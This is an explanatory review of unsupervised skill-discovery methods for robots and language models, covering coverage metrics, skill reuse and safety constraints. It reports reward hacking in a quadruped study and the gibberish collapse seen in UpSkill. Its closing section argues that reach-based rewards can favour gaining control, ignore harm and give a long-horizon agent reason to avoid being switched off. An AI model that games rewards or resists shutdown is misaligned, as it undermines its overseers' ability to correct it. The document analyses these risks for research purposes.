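Ant can reach many different states without going anywhere. Only two of the 29 numbers in its state give its position on the floor. If each of the other 27 could only be high or low, there would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations at every spot. An agent that reached a new combination at every step would need about 670,000 episodes of 200 steps to go through them all. This count is rough, because the body rules out many of the combinations but its joints also have far more than two positions.

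A reward for new states can favour flailing over walking. A gait repeats the same few postures, which soon become familiar, while an odd twitch can produce a posture the agent has never seen.

Park and colleagues scored the exploration methods generously, counting every square an agent had reached at any point in training, since such an agent may visit different places at different times. METRA still came first in most environments. The researchers compared the methods by hours of computation instead of steps because the underlying learning algorithms were very different. On camera images, for example, the exploration methods used Dreamer, which trains an agent inside a learned model of the environment.

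The exploration methods did better in the kitchen. An agent that moves its arm in many unusual ways will eventually hit a kettle or a cupboard door, so chaotic movement is less of a handicap there than on an open floor. Most methods completed all six kitchen tasks at some point in training, so Park and colleagues switched to stricter counts based on recent episodes or on the current policy.

### Robots that learn from camera images

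Camera images made the task harder for the earlier skill methods. DADS has to predict the next state, which here is a whole image, and Park and colleagues left it out of the camera-based tests because of the computation required. DIAYN's discriminator needs only some visible difference between skills, and images of a robot can differ in many ways without the robot travelling.

LSD fails because it limits latent distance by the straight-line distance between states. Each image in these tests has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and falling over changes a tenth of them by 0.5. The images before and after the fall are then 17.5 apart. If the robot crosses part of a coloured floor and every value changes by 0.1, the distance is 11.1. LSD could therefore give the robot more reward for falling over than for walking. METRA would give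 more reward for the walk if the walk took more steps than the fall.

### When another measure changes the ranking

The families had ranked differently on URLB, which measures task reward after a short period of further training. According to Park and colleagues, pure exploration methods led this and similar benchmarks by 2023. AIhub's *unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (2022) describes CIC as the first skill method to reach leading performance on URLB. But in the METRA comparison, CIC's skills explored little of the floor.

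The two rankings are compatible because they measure different things. Two of URLB's four walker tasks are standing and flipping, which do not require the agent to have crossed the floor, so varied experience with the body may prepare the agent for them better than long walks in many directions.

The CIC team's summary article on AIhub concludes that nothing is wrong with maximising mutual information and that what matters is how well a method approximates it. CIC's result is weak evidence for this because CIC also rewards state entropy explicitly, and we can't tell from the benchmark score alone how much of the improvement came from better estimates and how much from the added exploration.

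*An Empirical Investigation of Mutual Information Skill Learning* found a similar conflict within mutual information methods. On-policy training, which uses only experience from the current policy, gave better state coverage, but skills from off-policy training, which also reuses older experience, adapted to later tasks in fewer steps. Regularising the discriminator, which limits how closely it can fit its training data, improved results. The choice of mutual information bound and discriminator architecture had a large effect on performance in later tasks.

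However, on-policy training alone is probably not enough for DIAYN to learn skills that travel far. Park and colleagues trained Ant with on-policy experience in the LSD paper and with stored experience in the METRA paper, and DIAYN's skills covered little ground in both.

### Skills on real quadrupeds

On real robots, the choice of variables has had at least as much effect as the choice of algorithm. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, and then ran them on the real machine. The experiment compared three versions of DIAYN's single discriminator with a set of three discriminators. Coverage was the share of occupied bins, averaged over nine variables for velocity, rotation and tilt:

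| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the direction of gravity | 49.6% |
| The same, plus all joint positions and velocities | 22.2% |
| All of these variables, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with the most information produced the lowest coverage. Its reward rose fastest, but in most of the skills the agent just stood still in different poses. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning the agent earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted.

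Dividing the state variables among several discriminators reduces the reward for skills that differ only in pose. Suppose 100 skills differ only in their joint angles. A single discriminator that receives all the variables can identify each skill, so every skill gets the maximum reward of ln 100 = 4.61 nats. With three discriminators, only the one that receives the joint angles can identify them. The other two guess uniformly and contribute nothing, so the average reward is 1.54 nats. To receive the other two thirds, the skills must also differ in velocity and tilt.

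The gain over the best single discriminator is 9.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 18.3%. The measure is somewhat unfair to the version with full information, because it leaves out the joint variables in which that version's skills differed. But the stationary skills would be a poor result for a walking robot on any measure.

The robot's reward also reflected some human preferences, since it included penalties for bouncing, rolling and pitching, high torque, abrupt changes in action and collisions. They protect a real machine, but a robot standing still incurs almost none of them, so they may have favored poses. To prepare the skills for the real world, the researchers varied friction, mass, motor strength and delays in simulation. The real A1 then performed the skills reliably, although the coverage figures come only from simulation.

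In the earlier *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) used recordings to get recognisable gaits. They observe that skills learned without supervision often differ only in direction, speed or position. They gave a quadruped robot called Solo 8 unlabelled clips of six movements: crawling, walking, trotting, leaping, waving and a stilted walk. One discriminator rewarded the robot for moving like the recordings, and another rewarded it for making its skills distinguishable. The policy learned to separate the movements into skills that a user could select, and it worked on the real robot without further training. As with the recorded human motions that Rho and colleagues used, people had chosen in advance which movements were worth learning.

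### What coverage counts

Floor coverage rewards skills that travel to different places. If each walking skill crosses 40 squares that no other skill crosses, and non-walking skills stay in their starting square, a set of 16 walking skills covers about 640 squares. LSD's mixed set has five walking skills and covers about 200. It scores less than a third as high, although it contains rotations and flips that the other set lacks.

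The measure is even cruder on the half-cheetah, because the robot can move only along a line. Two skills are enough for full coverage, one that runs as far forwards as possible and one that runs as far backwards. The other 14 could run at different speeds, do backflips or lie still without changing the result.

Counts from different papers are also hard to compare. Park and colleagues counted squares from 200 random runs in the LSD paper and from 48 in the METRA paper, and more runs will usually reach more squares. When 48 runs draw at random from 24 kitchen skills, about three skills on average are never drawn, so they cannot add to the count.

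For some methods, researchers also help choose which variables to vary. They often restrict the discriminator to the robot's position on the floor, a restriction known as the x-y prior. Counting floor squares then measures the same variables the designer chose. Park and colleagues object that someone has to specify the important variables and that the agent neglects everything else. In their Ant tests, LSD reached further without this prior than DIAYN and DADS did with it, which makes that comparison more convincing. In their robot-arm tests, however, they made all the skill methods, including LSD, focus on the object, and then measured how widely it moved.

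Smith and colleagues argue that, without such guidance, a skill set can be "trivially diverse". They imagine a cooking robot that learns from camera images. It could learn many distinguishable ways to knock spices off a shelf without ever putting any in the food. This robot would score highly on a count of visible arrangements, although it could not make one dish spicier than another.

Their method, DIVRS, uses a few example tasks to choose the variables:

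1. Collect experience on the example tasks, for which a random policy was good enough in their experiments.
2. Train a network to predict future reward from the state, and compress the features it uses.
3. Train skills with a DIAYN-style objective in which the discriminator receives only those features.

The agent does not have to solve the example tasks, but it needs some reward from them, so the method is only partly unsupervised. The designer also chooses example tasks instead of variables. If no example task involves spiciness, the features may leave it out.

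The nine-variable measure for the A1 avoids the focus on position, but it divides each variable into 50 bins and checks each variable separately. In principle, 50 states in which all nine variables rise together would fill every bin and score 100%, even though there are about two million billion possible combinations of bins. A high score therefore shows that each variable took many values, but not that the robot could combine a given speed with a given turn or tilt.

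The test environments favour some methods. In METRA's tests, a robot can usually undo a movement about as easily as it made it, so METRA's trouble with places that are easy to leave but hard to reach seldom matters. Park and colleagues had not tried METRA on Atari games, or on environments whose rules change or that hide part of the state.

*UpSkill* (2026) extends mutual information skill learning from robots to language models trained on reasoning problems. It connects the objective to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A language model has no physical position, so researchers need another way to decide which differences between its answers count.

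## Whether skills add up to capability

A skill set is useful if it makes later tasks easier to learn. It amounts to a growing capability only if training keeps extending what the agent can do. Growth can mean learning more skills, combining earlier skills to reach further, or having skills that keep working in environments where the agent has not trained. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

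### Ways to reuse a skill set

The simplest approach is to try every skill on the new task, keep the one that earns the most reward, and train it further. Eysenbach and colleagues did this with DIAYN's skills for the half-cheetah, the hopper and the ant, using five random seeds. They copied both the policy network and the value network, which predicts future reward. The value network had only learned to predict the discriminator's reward, but for the best skills that reward was close to the task reward, and copying the value network sped up learning further.

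On all three robots, the pre-trained networks learned the task in fewer steps than networks with random weights. The learning curves exclude the pre-training steps and don't show whether the variety of skills mattered. No ant skill earned more reward than standing still, so much of the ant's advantage may come from having learned not to fall over, which a single policy could learn too.

Frozen skills can also serve as the actions of a higher-level controller. The controller observes the state, picks a value of z, and runs that skill for a fixed number of steps before picking again. If each skill runs for 100 steps, a 1,000-step episode needs only ten decisions. Freezing the skills avoids a problem that Eysenbach and colleagues describe in earlier hierarchical methods, where a controller trained together with its skills stops choosing the bad ones, which then cannot improve.

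"Diversity Is All You Need" tested a controller that chooses among learned skills on two tasks. An ant had to visit five points in a fixed order, earning a reward only on reaching each one, and a half-cheetah had to clear hurdles. The controller chose a new skill every 100 steps for the ant and every ten steps for the half-cheetah. On both tasks, DIAYN with a controller did better than TRPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that learn the task directly, and better than the exploration method VIME. The ant did better still when the discriminator received only its centre of mass, which in effect let the designer hint at which skills the task would need.

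An agent can even choose a skill without any training on the task. Given a recording of the states an expert passed through, DIAYN's discriminator can pick the skill most likely to have produced them:

$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z}\prod_{t}q(z\mid s_t)$$

Because the discriminator's probabilities are multiplied across states, small differences compound quickly. If it gives one skill 60% and another 40% in each of ten states, the first is about 58 times as likely as the second. The half-cheetah imitated an expert that stood upright, one that flipped and one that fell on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand. This imitation method can only select from behaviours the agent has already learned.

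METRA can also choose a skill from a goal, by pointing the skill vector z from the current state towards the goal in the latent space. If the skills are discrete, it picks the one whose latent dimension has to increase the most. Park and colleagues compared METRA with LEXA, DIAYN and LSD on five goal-reaching tasks, with eight seeds, and METRA did best on all five. LEXA, which trains a separate policy for reaching goals, had some success on three tasks but did poorly with the ant and the humanoid.

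### Counting the first stage

In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues also trained controllers on top of frozen skills for five tasks, with four seeds. METRA's skills performed best or nearly the best in a comparison with skills from LSD, CIC, DIAYN and DADS. Because all five methods learned skills first, the comparison is good evidence that METRA's skills are more useful than the others, but it doesn't show that learning skills first takes less experience than learning the task directly.

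Whether learning skills first saves training steps overall depends on how many tasks share the skills. If the first stage takes ten million steps and saves one million on each later task, it takes ten tasks to recover the initial steps. With only one task, the first stage uses nine million more steps than it saves, which is a large loss unless steps without a task reward take very little time and compute.

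METRA uses a lot of experience. It makes one training update for every four steps in the kitchen and one for every 16 steps with the quadruped and the humanoid. More frequent updates would normally let an agent learn more from the same experience. But in their 2026 paper on GenDa, Park and colleagues found that these made METRA and CSF unstable, which they attribute to old trajectories with outdated skill labels. GenDa relabels these trajectories and could use the extra updates.

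They also compared two lengths of GenDa's first stage on the humanoid, which is the most direct evidence here on what a longer first stage buys:

| Humanoid task, success rate | 2 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, random goal | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Random start, random goal | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Easier maze | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Harder maze | 0.14 | 0.41 |

With four seeds, the differences in the first two lines are within the noise. The extra steps seem to matter mainly in the harder maze. The controllers in that test trained for only 20,000 interaction steps, so even the shorter first stage took 100 times as many. Park and colleagues compared GenDa with other pre-trained agents, but their results table includes no agent trained on the task from scratch.

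### Skills in unfamiliar places

GenDa's other change addresses the failure described earlier, in which METRA's robot stopped following z when it started from a different spot. A policy that receives the robot's position can learn to walk in one way at the centre of the floor and has no reason to learn what to do elsewhere. GenDa therefore hides this kind of information from the policy. An encoder turns the state s into a code ℓ, which the policy receives in place of s, and training maximises

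$$I(\ell;s)-I(\ell;\phi(s))$$

The first term rewards a code that contains information about the state, and the second penalises information that φ(s) already contains. Because φ measures how far the robot has travelled, it mostly captures location, which leaves posture and joint movement for ℓ. When Park and colleagues reconstructed camera images from the two codes, φ had kept the background colour and ℓ the robot's pose.

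They then trained controllers to reach goals with frozen skills. The robots numbered in the table received numerical states, and every result is an average over four seeds:

| Success rate | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, harder maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
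| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

METRA's success rate with the humanoid fell from 52% to 4% when the starting position varied, even though the body and the floor stayed the same. On the quadruped, METRA did slightly better than GenDa from the usual start but far worse from a random one, so testing only from the usual start would have hidden most of the difference between them.

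Without the encoder, GenDa reached high coverage with the quadruped during pre-training, but its controller then performed poorly from random starts. The coverage scores therefore did not reflect a fault that made the skills hard to reuse.

The encoder also helped when the background changed. In tests with camera images, GenDa kept 81% of its original performance on floors of a single unfamiliar colour and 62% on floors with a colour gradient. Without the encoder, it kept 41% and 23%, respectively. These changes to the environment are modest. The mazes add walls, but the robot's body and the physics stay the same. A controller also still has to train in each new setting. Park and colleagues add that rewarding temporal distance favours large movements, which hinders the fine control needed to handle objects.

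### Why a skill set stops growing

A fixed list limits how many skills an agent can accumulate. Once N skills are easy to tell apart, mutual information is close to its maximum of ln N. If an agent with 50 skills discovers a useful new behaviour late in training, it has to replace one of the 50 existing behaviours to keep it. Each skill added to the list raises the maximum by less than the one before, and going from 50 to 51 adds only 0.02 nats. A continuous skill variable z removes the limit on number, but METRA's skills then differ only in the few directions that z can represent.

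Resets limit how far the skills can go, however long training continues. Suppose a corridor has 41 cells and the agent is reset to cell 21 after every four moves. The skill that goes furthest right ends in cell 25. A controller could reach cell 41 by running that skill five times in a row, but only if the skill still walks right from cell 25 onwards, where it has never trained.

A reset also undoes whatever the agent has changed. If one kitchen skill opens the microwave, the door is shut again when the next episode begins, so a skill for putting something inside would have to open the door itself. In DIAYN and METRA, no skill can start from another's result or call another skill, so the skills are only alternatives. UPSIDE grows skills as a tree, which lets later skills start where earlier ones end.

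### Sequences of codes

In *Entropic Desired Dynamics for Intrinsic Control* (2021), Hansen, Desjardins and colleagues extended VIC so that an agent can follow one skill after another without losing track of where it is. They note that a program that draws z from a fixed distribution can draw any z in any state, so z can't stand for a place too far away to reach before the skill ends. Running each skill for longer doesn't solve this, because the agent then gets its reward less often and learns more slowly.

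Their method, EDDICT, treats codes as coordinates on a map. A network f gives the current state's position on the map, and each new code is a short random displacement from there:

1. Draw a random displacement Δ and set the target to z = f(s) + Δ.
2. Follow the policy for K steps, ending in state s′.
3. Reward the policy according to how close f(s′) is to z.
4. Train f so that f(s′) − f(s) is close to Δ.
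5. Repeat from s′.

Each target is near the agent's current position, so the agent can usually reach it, but a series of targets can lead far away. The displacements are random, so many of them cancel out. The typical distance on the map grows with the square root of the number of targets, so 100 targets take the agent about ten times as far as one.

Hansen and colleagues tested EDDICT on six Atari games without giving the agent the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and rare rewards, the agent visited about 1,170 different positions per episode, compared with 380 for DIAYN. EDDICT averaged 30.9 points, while DIAYN and the other two skill methods tested scored zero. EDDICT also gave the largest codes to the other rooms, which are the hardest places to reach.

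The advantage was not general, since DIAYN had the highest score in three of the six games, and exploration methods that train a single policy, such as random network distillation, scored far higher in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hansen and colleagues also point out that adding displacements can't represent moves that are irreversible or that work only in certain states. If a door locks behind the agent, the map still implies that the opposite displacement leads back.

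EDDICT reaches further by chaining short moves, but it does not learn larger skills from them. Its controller is a fixed random rule, and each move stays as short as before.

### Skills made of skills

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes an agent that builds larger skills from smaller ones. At the lowest level, a skill is a change of position that the agent tries to achieve within n actions. The agent learns a policy for reaching such goals and a box around itself that contains the goals it can reach. During training, it alternates between practising goals inside and just outside the box, and resizing or moving the box to match what the policy can do.

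The next level up uses the same procedure, but its actions are the goals in the lower level's box. If n is 10, a skill at the lowest level lasts up to 10 actions, one at the second level up to 100, and one at the third up to 1,000. The maximum length of a skill therefore grows exponentially with the number of levels, while no policy has to learn a sequence of more than 10 decisions. The agent also starts practice from states it reached with its top-level skills, so the range of starting states expands as the skills do.

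An ant with three levels of skills and a controller on top learned to reach goals throughout an area of 800 by 800 units. The longest trips took more than 13 minutes of movement. Agents with an extra level did better than those without it, often by a wide margin. The ant's area is 40,000 times as large as the published 4 by 4 area that the paper cites for DIAYN, and about 700 times as large as the 30 by 30 area it cites for DADS.

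Those ratios exaggerate what the objective alone achieved. The agent had a model of the environment, which it needed to simulate its lower-level skills. Its goals were also restricted to the position of its torso, so the designer had already decided that growth meant reaching more positions. A smaller test in the same simulator is better evidence for the way the new method learns goals, because every method had the same task. The new method succeeded, while DIAYN and DADS failed.

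The growth signal also became too weak once the box was large. The objective rewards the logarithm of the box's width, so widening a side from 10 to 11 units adds 0.095 nats, but widening it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. Having the network output the logarithm of the width fixed this, because equal changes in the output then multiply the width by the same factor and earn the same reward at any size.

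The method also does not work in mazes or with camera images, because a box expands only if the agent can reach the states next to it. In addition, the designer sets the number of levels in advance. The agent fills out these levels but never adds more, so its reach grows a great deal during training and then stops.

### Skill rewards in language models

A language model's answer has no position on a floor, but an observer can still try to tell which skill produced it. *UpSkill* adapts CSF's approach to this setting. The prompt begins with a strategy number z from 1 to 5, and training rewards the model when its answer depends on that number. Each token (a word or part of a word) earns

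$$\ln\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the strategy in use gives the next token a probability of 0.8 and the other four give it 0.1, the average is 0.24 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.24) = 1.20 nats. The full reward adds up these amounts over the answer and can include a reward for correctness and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

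With five strategies, the exact mutual information between strategy and answer cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats. Yet in the two Qwen runs with the highest accuracy during training, the skill reward averaged 8.05 over the last 100 steps. This is probably because the reward's denominator weights all strategies equally at every token, even when the answer so far already makes clear which one is running. Under this approximation, which DADS also makes, an answer keeps earning reward for differing from what the other strategies would write. A high skill reward was not needed for good results, since the Qwen run that did best on new problems averaged only 0.43.

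The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and three small open models: Qwen 2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. After training on 2,000 problems, each model attempted 500 new ones once with each strategy. In each cell, the first figure is the average success rate of a single attempt and the second is the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved:

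| Training reward | Qwen | Llama | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.4% / 86.0% | 77.0% / 90.4% | 31.2% / 70.4% |
| Correctness | 58.5% / 89.8% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 36.2% / 75.6% |
| Correctness and skill | 64.7% / 93.0% | 78.0% / 94.0% | 20.4% / 60.6% |
| Skill only | 61.6% / 91.2% | 75.2% / 91.2% | 21.8% / 62.0% |

With the skill reward, Qwen solved 16 more of the 500 problems in five attempts than it did when trained on correctness alone, and Llama solved four more. Llama's accuracy on a single attempt was six points lower, and R1 did worse on both measures. These results come from the best of several settings, and the researchers did not evaluate runs that had collapsed. In a common form of collapse, the answers were useless because each strategy produced gibberish, though of a distinct kind that made the strategies easy to tell apart.

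### Wider ability or more varied answers

Some of the learned strategies differed only on the surface. One Qwen model answered in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax, depending on z. A Llama model had a chaotic strategy that solved 54.6% of problems, a narrative one that solved 79.2%, and two that were similar to each other. The researchers tried rewarding differences in meaning, measured by a separate network that encodes whole answers, but training often became unstable. Using ten or twenty strategies did not raise the share of problems solved, perhaps because many of these problems have only one or two natural solutions.

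A model can solve more problems by giving more varied answers, even when it is no more capable. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts have a 75% chance of at least one success. If training splits the same behaviour into one strategy that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but trying each once has a 91% chance of at least one success.

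*UpSkill* proves that the improvement over several attempts is tied to mutual information, assuming the strategies average back to the original model. Under that assumption, if the original model has no chance of solving a problem, neither does any strategy. The theorem can therefore explain better use of existing ability but not new ability.

A small arithmetic test shows a trade-off between succeeding in one attempt and succeeding within five. A tiny model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Trained on correctness alone, it settled on one answer per problem and solved 79.3% of problems whether it had one attempt or five. With the skill reward, single attempts succeeded only 39.0% of the time, but five attempts solved 89.7%. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model instead of the skill reward, the best run did better on both, solving 91.7%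 in one attempt and 94.4% in five.

Qwen's single attempts on GSM8K also improved, which goes beyond the theory. They improved even when the model was trained with the skill reward alone, which contains no information about which answers are correct. Such a reward can hardly have taught the model new arithmetic, so the gain more likely came from ability it already had. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training, models with the skill reward did no better overall than models without it, and Llama did worse than before training.

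*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) directly rewards success over several attempts. Varied answers earn more only if they help solve the problem, so a model gains nothing just by switching to Spanish. The paper reports that this training increased the variety of answers and that the added exploration also improved the model's ability to exploit what it found.

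One could test whether either reward lets a model solve more problems by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, training has made solutions it could already find more likely. *UpSkill*'s main results stop at five attempts, which is too few to tell.

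## Reach, control and harm

An agent that earns reward for reaching many distinguishable states can often earn more by changing its surroundings than by moving around in them. This suggests the reward also encourages gaining control. But the reward depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on whether they are harmful, so an agent could also do damage without gaining much control.

### From reach to control

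In the nine-cell corridor, the agent can earn at most ln 9 = 2.20 nats from its final state. The table shows how this maximum changes if the corridor is longer or contains objects. These maximums hold if the agent has plenty of skills, and enough moves to set every object as it likes and still end in any cell.

| Corridor | End states | Maximum, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cells | 9 | 2.20 |
| Ten cells | 10 | 2.30 |
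| Nine cells and a lamp that the agent can switch on or off | 18 | 2.89 |
| Nine cells and a block that the agent can carry to any cell | 81 | 4.39 |
| Nine cells and ten lamps | 9,216 | 9.13 |

Each extra cell adds one state and increases the reward by less than the one before. Each lamp doubles the number of states, so it adds 0.69 nats no matter how many lamps there already are. A door adds all the states in the room behind it, and a tool adds the states the agent can reach by using it. The same arithmetic applies to people who respond to what the agent does.

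Experiments give this argument some support. VIC's agent learned to push blocks, and agents trained with CSD, a method from Park and colleagues, learned to move objects. But VIC's environment was tiny, and CSD's distance measure is designed to favour changes that are hard to achieve.

Without such a measure, an agent may largely ignore objects. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) put five kinds of simulated robot in a room with a box. With every robot, LSD's skills moved the box to fewer places than skills also rewarded for satisfying a preference that the box travel far.

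### Limits on the incentive

The ln N ceiling weakens the argument for methods with a fixed list of skills. An agent with nine skills can earn the full ln 9 without touching the lamp. A robot with 50 skills can reach its ceiling with 50 postures, so it may never reach the point where objects are the only source of new states.

METRA has no such ceiling, but it gives at most one unit of reward per step, however large the effect. A robot that presses a button and then stands by for 40 steps while a building floods can earn at most 41 units. It could earn the same amount by walking across an open floor for 41 steps.

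Resets also stop the agent from accumulating control, because they undo whatever it has changed.

Another limit is that VIC's skill reward trains an agent to learn which options it has in its present state, but not to look for states where it would have more. Gregor and colleagues draw this distinction in their paper on VIC. An agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor would have more options in cell 5, but it gets no reward for going there first to gain them.

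However, a small change could turn one kind of agent into the other. VIC's baseline estimates empowerment in each start state, and a designer could use that estimate as a reward. An agent would also have a reason to seek options if it ran one skill after another without a reset and tried to maximise the total reward, because the state where one skill ended would determine how much reward it could get from the next. Whether an agent seeks control therefore depends heavily on how far into the future its objective counts reward.

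### What a broken robot is worth

Papers on safer skill discovery mostly describe a different danger, which is that the objectives do not distinguish safe behaviour from harmful behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues point out that existing methods link skills to changes in the environment regardless of whether those changes are safe or desirable. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes hazardous behaviour to exploration that treats all regions alike.

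Suppose there is a ledge beside cell 7 of the corridor. If the robot jumps off, it breaks and cannot move for the rest of the episode. Being broken is a tenth end state, so it raises the maximum from 2.20 to 2.30 nats, as much as a tenth cell would.

With only nine skills, breaking the robot doesn't change the score. There are ten ways to choose nine of the ten end states, all with the same score, and nine of them include the broken robot. DIAYN would discourage the jump if the jump ended the episode, because the robot would lose the reward for the remaining steps. If the episode continues, the broken robot can lie still and collect reward for being easy to recognise.

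If the robot can smash a vase and still walk to any cell, there are 18 end states, nine with the vase intact and nine with it broken. This raises the maximum by 0.69 nats, more than six times as much as breaking the robot does, because a broken robot cannot move.

A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each breakage. With ten equally likely skills, a penalty above 1.39 nats is enough, because the agent then scores higher by duplicating a harmless skill than by breaking. If the agent can also choose how often to run each skill, no finite penalty removes breakage completely. With a penalty of c nats, the best share of episodes that end in breakage is

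$$p=\frac{e^{-c}}{9+e^{-c}}$$

This is one in ten without a penalty, one in 25 with a penalty of 1 nat, and about one in 1,300 with a penalty of 5 nats. It never reaches zero, because the first rare visits to a new state add entropy faster than any fixed penalty reduces reward.

### Without resets

If nobody repairs the robot, breaking it ends its exploration permanently. Whether this deters the robot depends on which rewards its training counts. A skill trained only on the reward up to its own last step still earns its full reward for breaking the robot, because only the skills that would have run afterwards lose reward.

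An agent that counts those later skills has a strong reason to stay intact. Breaking itself would gain it about 0.1 nats once but lose it up to 2.20 nats on every later run, because every skill would then end in the same state and earn nothing. The same reward doesn't discourage it from smashing the vase, since it could still walk to nine different cells afterward and earn 2.20 nats each time. An agent rewarded for how many options it has, whether or not it uses them, would keep the vase intact, because smashing it would reduce the number of possible end states from 18 to nine.

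A person switching the robot off for good affects its later rewards just as breaking would. An agent that plans far enough ahead to protect itself from the ledge would also have a reason to avoid the switch, if it could learn what the switch does. This is the strongest version of the argument from reach to control. It applies to agents with long horizons and no resets, whereas the standard versions of VIC, DIAYN and METRA train in short episodes. Indifference to harm does not require a long horizon and affects all three methods.

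### Safety constraints on a real robot

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real Unitree A1 quadruped for five hours, mostly without resets. People had to carry it back when it left the training area. In their method, URSA, each skill is a target for the robot's average posture, which a network summarises in two numbers. URSA also rewards the robot for moving forwards.

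URSA has two safeguards. The designer first defines a set of safe states, in this case those in which the robot is upright. The robot draws new targets from a store of up to 4,096 postures, and it adds only postures from safe states. When the store is full, each addition replaces the stored posture that is closest to its own nearest neighbour, so the store spreads out over safe postures.

The second safeguard is a network that predicts the future cost C of running a skill. Safe states have a cost of zero or less and unsafe states a positive cost. The robot then maximises

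$$J=(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{skill}}-\lambda\,C$$

Here $J_{\text{skill}}$ combines the forward reward with closeness to the target posture. The weight λ rises when the predicted cost is above zero, and if it reaches 1, only safety counts. This avoids having to choose a fixed penalty. But C is a sum over time, so if upright states have a negative cost, long upright periods can offset a brief fall.

In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as two other methods, one that learns a single gait and one that learns eight good ones. These methods differ from URSA in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the constraint itself reduces coverage. Variety also helped the robot cope with damage. URSA did best in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones, but the real tests had only two runs each.

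URSA protects the robot only from dangers the designer anticipated. Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety boundaries from data instead. Hussonnois and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method, safety-aware skill discovery, which trains a critic on constraints the user defines in advance.

### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

Some behaviour is easier to show than to define. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, trained a classifier on four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. For each step from state s to state s′, the classifier gives a probability p̂ that the step comes from a wanted video. The method, DoDont, multiplies METRA's reward by this probability:

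$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

Here the guidance increased coverage. METRA's quadruped mostly rolled across the floor, whereas DoDont's ran upright and got further. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in every direction. In another test, the left side of the environment was hazardous and the right side was safe. METRA explored both, while DoDont stayed mainly on the right.

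A hand-written rule did even better in the hazard test, where safe states are easy to define. It did worse when a half-cheetah had to run without flipping over, because running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping. Videos therefore seem most useful for behaviour that is hard to put into a formula, though someone still has to know which unwanted behaviour to film. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their videos came from the training environment and such videos are not readily available in practice.

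Multiplying the reward by p̂ works better than adding p̂ to it, because a robot can collect an added p̂ at every step without going anywhere. With multiplication, a robot that stands still earns nothing, however safe its position. None of the additive versions that Kim and colleagues tried did as well. Luan and colleagues found the same with their own guidance signal when an ant had to avoid four holes, scoring 1,149 for safe coverage with multiplication and 354 with addition.

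However, multiplication reduces the reward for a hazardous step without making it negative. Suppose cells 6 and 7 of the corridor are hazardous, and the classifier gives steps into them a probability of 0.1 and steps into cells 8 and 9 a probability of 0.9. A skill that walks from cell 5 to cell 9 earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0, while one that stays in cell 5 earns nothing, so the agent will cross the hazard unless it can find a safe way round.

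### Preferences over places and whole behaviours

People can also give feedback during training, which lets them react to behaviour that nobody expected. In CDP, a 2023 method also developed by Hussonnois and colleagues, people indicate which regions of the environment they prefer, and the agent then learns skills for reaching goals there. But an agent can reach a preferred region in an unacceptable way. Hussonnois and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

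Their 2025 method, HaSD, therefore uses preferences between whole stretches of behaviour. A network learns a reward $\hat r$ that explains these choices, and the agent maximises $\alpha\hat r$ plus a distance reward like LSD's. Raising α gives the preferences more weight relative to variety, which makes the skills safer but reduces coverage. In one version, the policy receives α as an input, so users can choose its value after training.

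Hussonnois and colleagues tested the skills in a round room with four hazardous areas. A controller had to choose skills to reach random goals and got no information about the hazards:

| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

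HaSD cut the safety cost by 44% and reached almost as many goals as LSD. SMERL, which learns varied skills only after it has learned to satisfy the reward, was safest when it learned from preferences, but its skills missed nearly a third of the goals.

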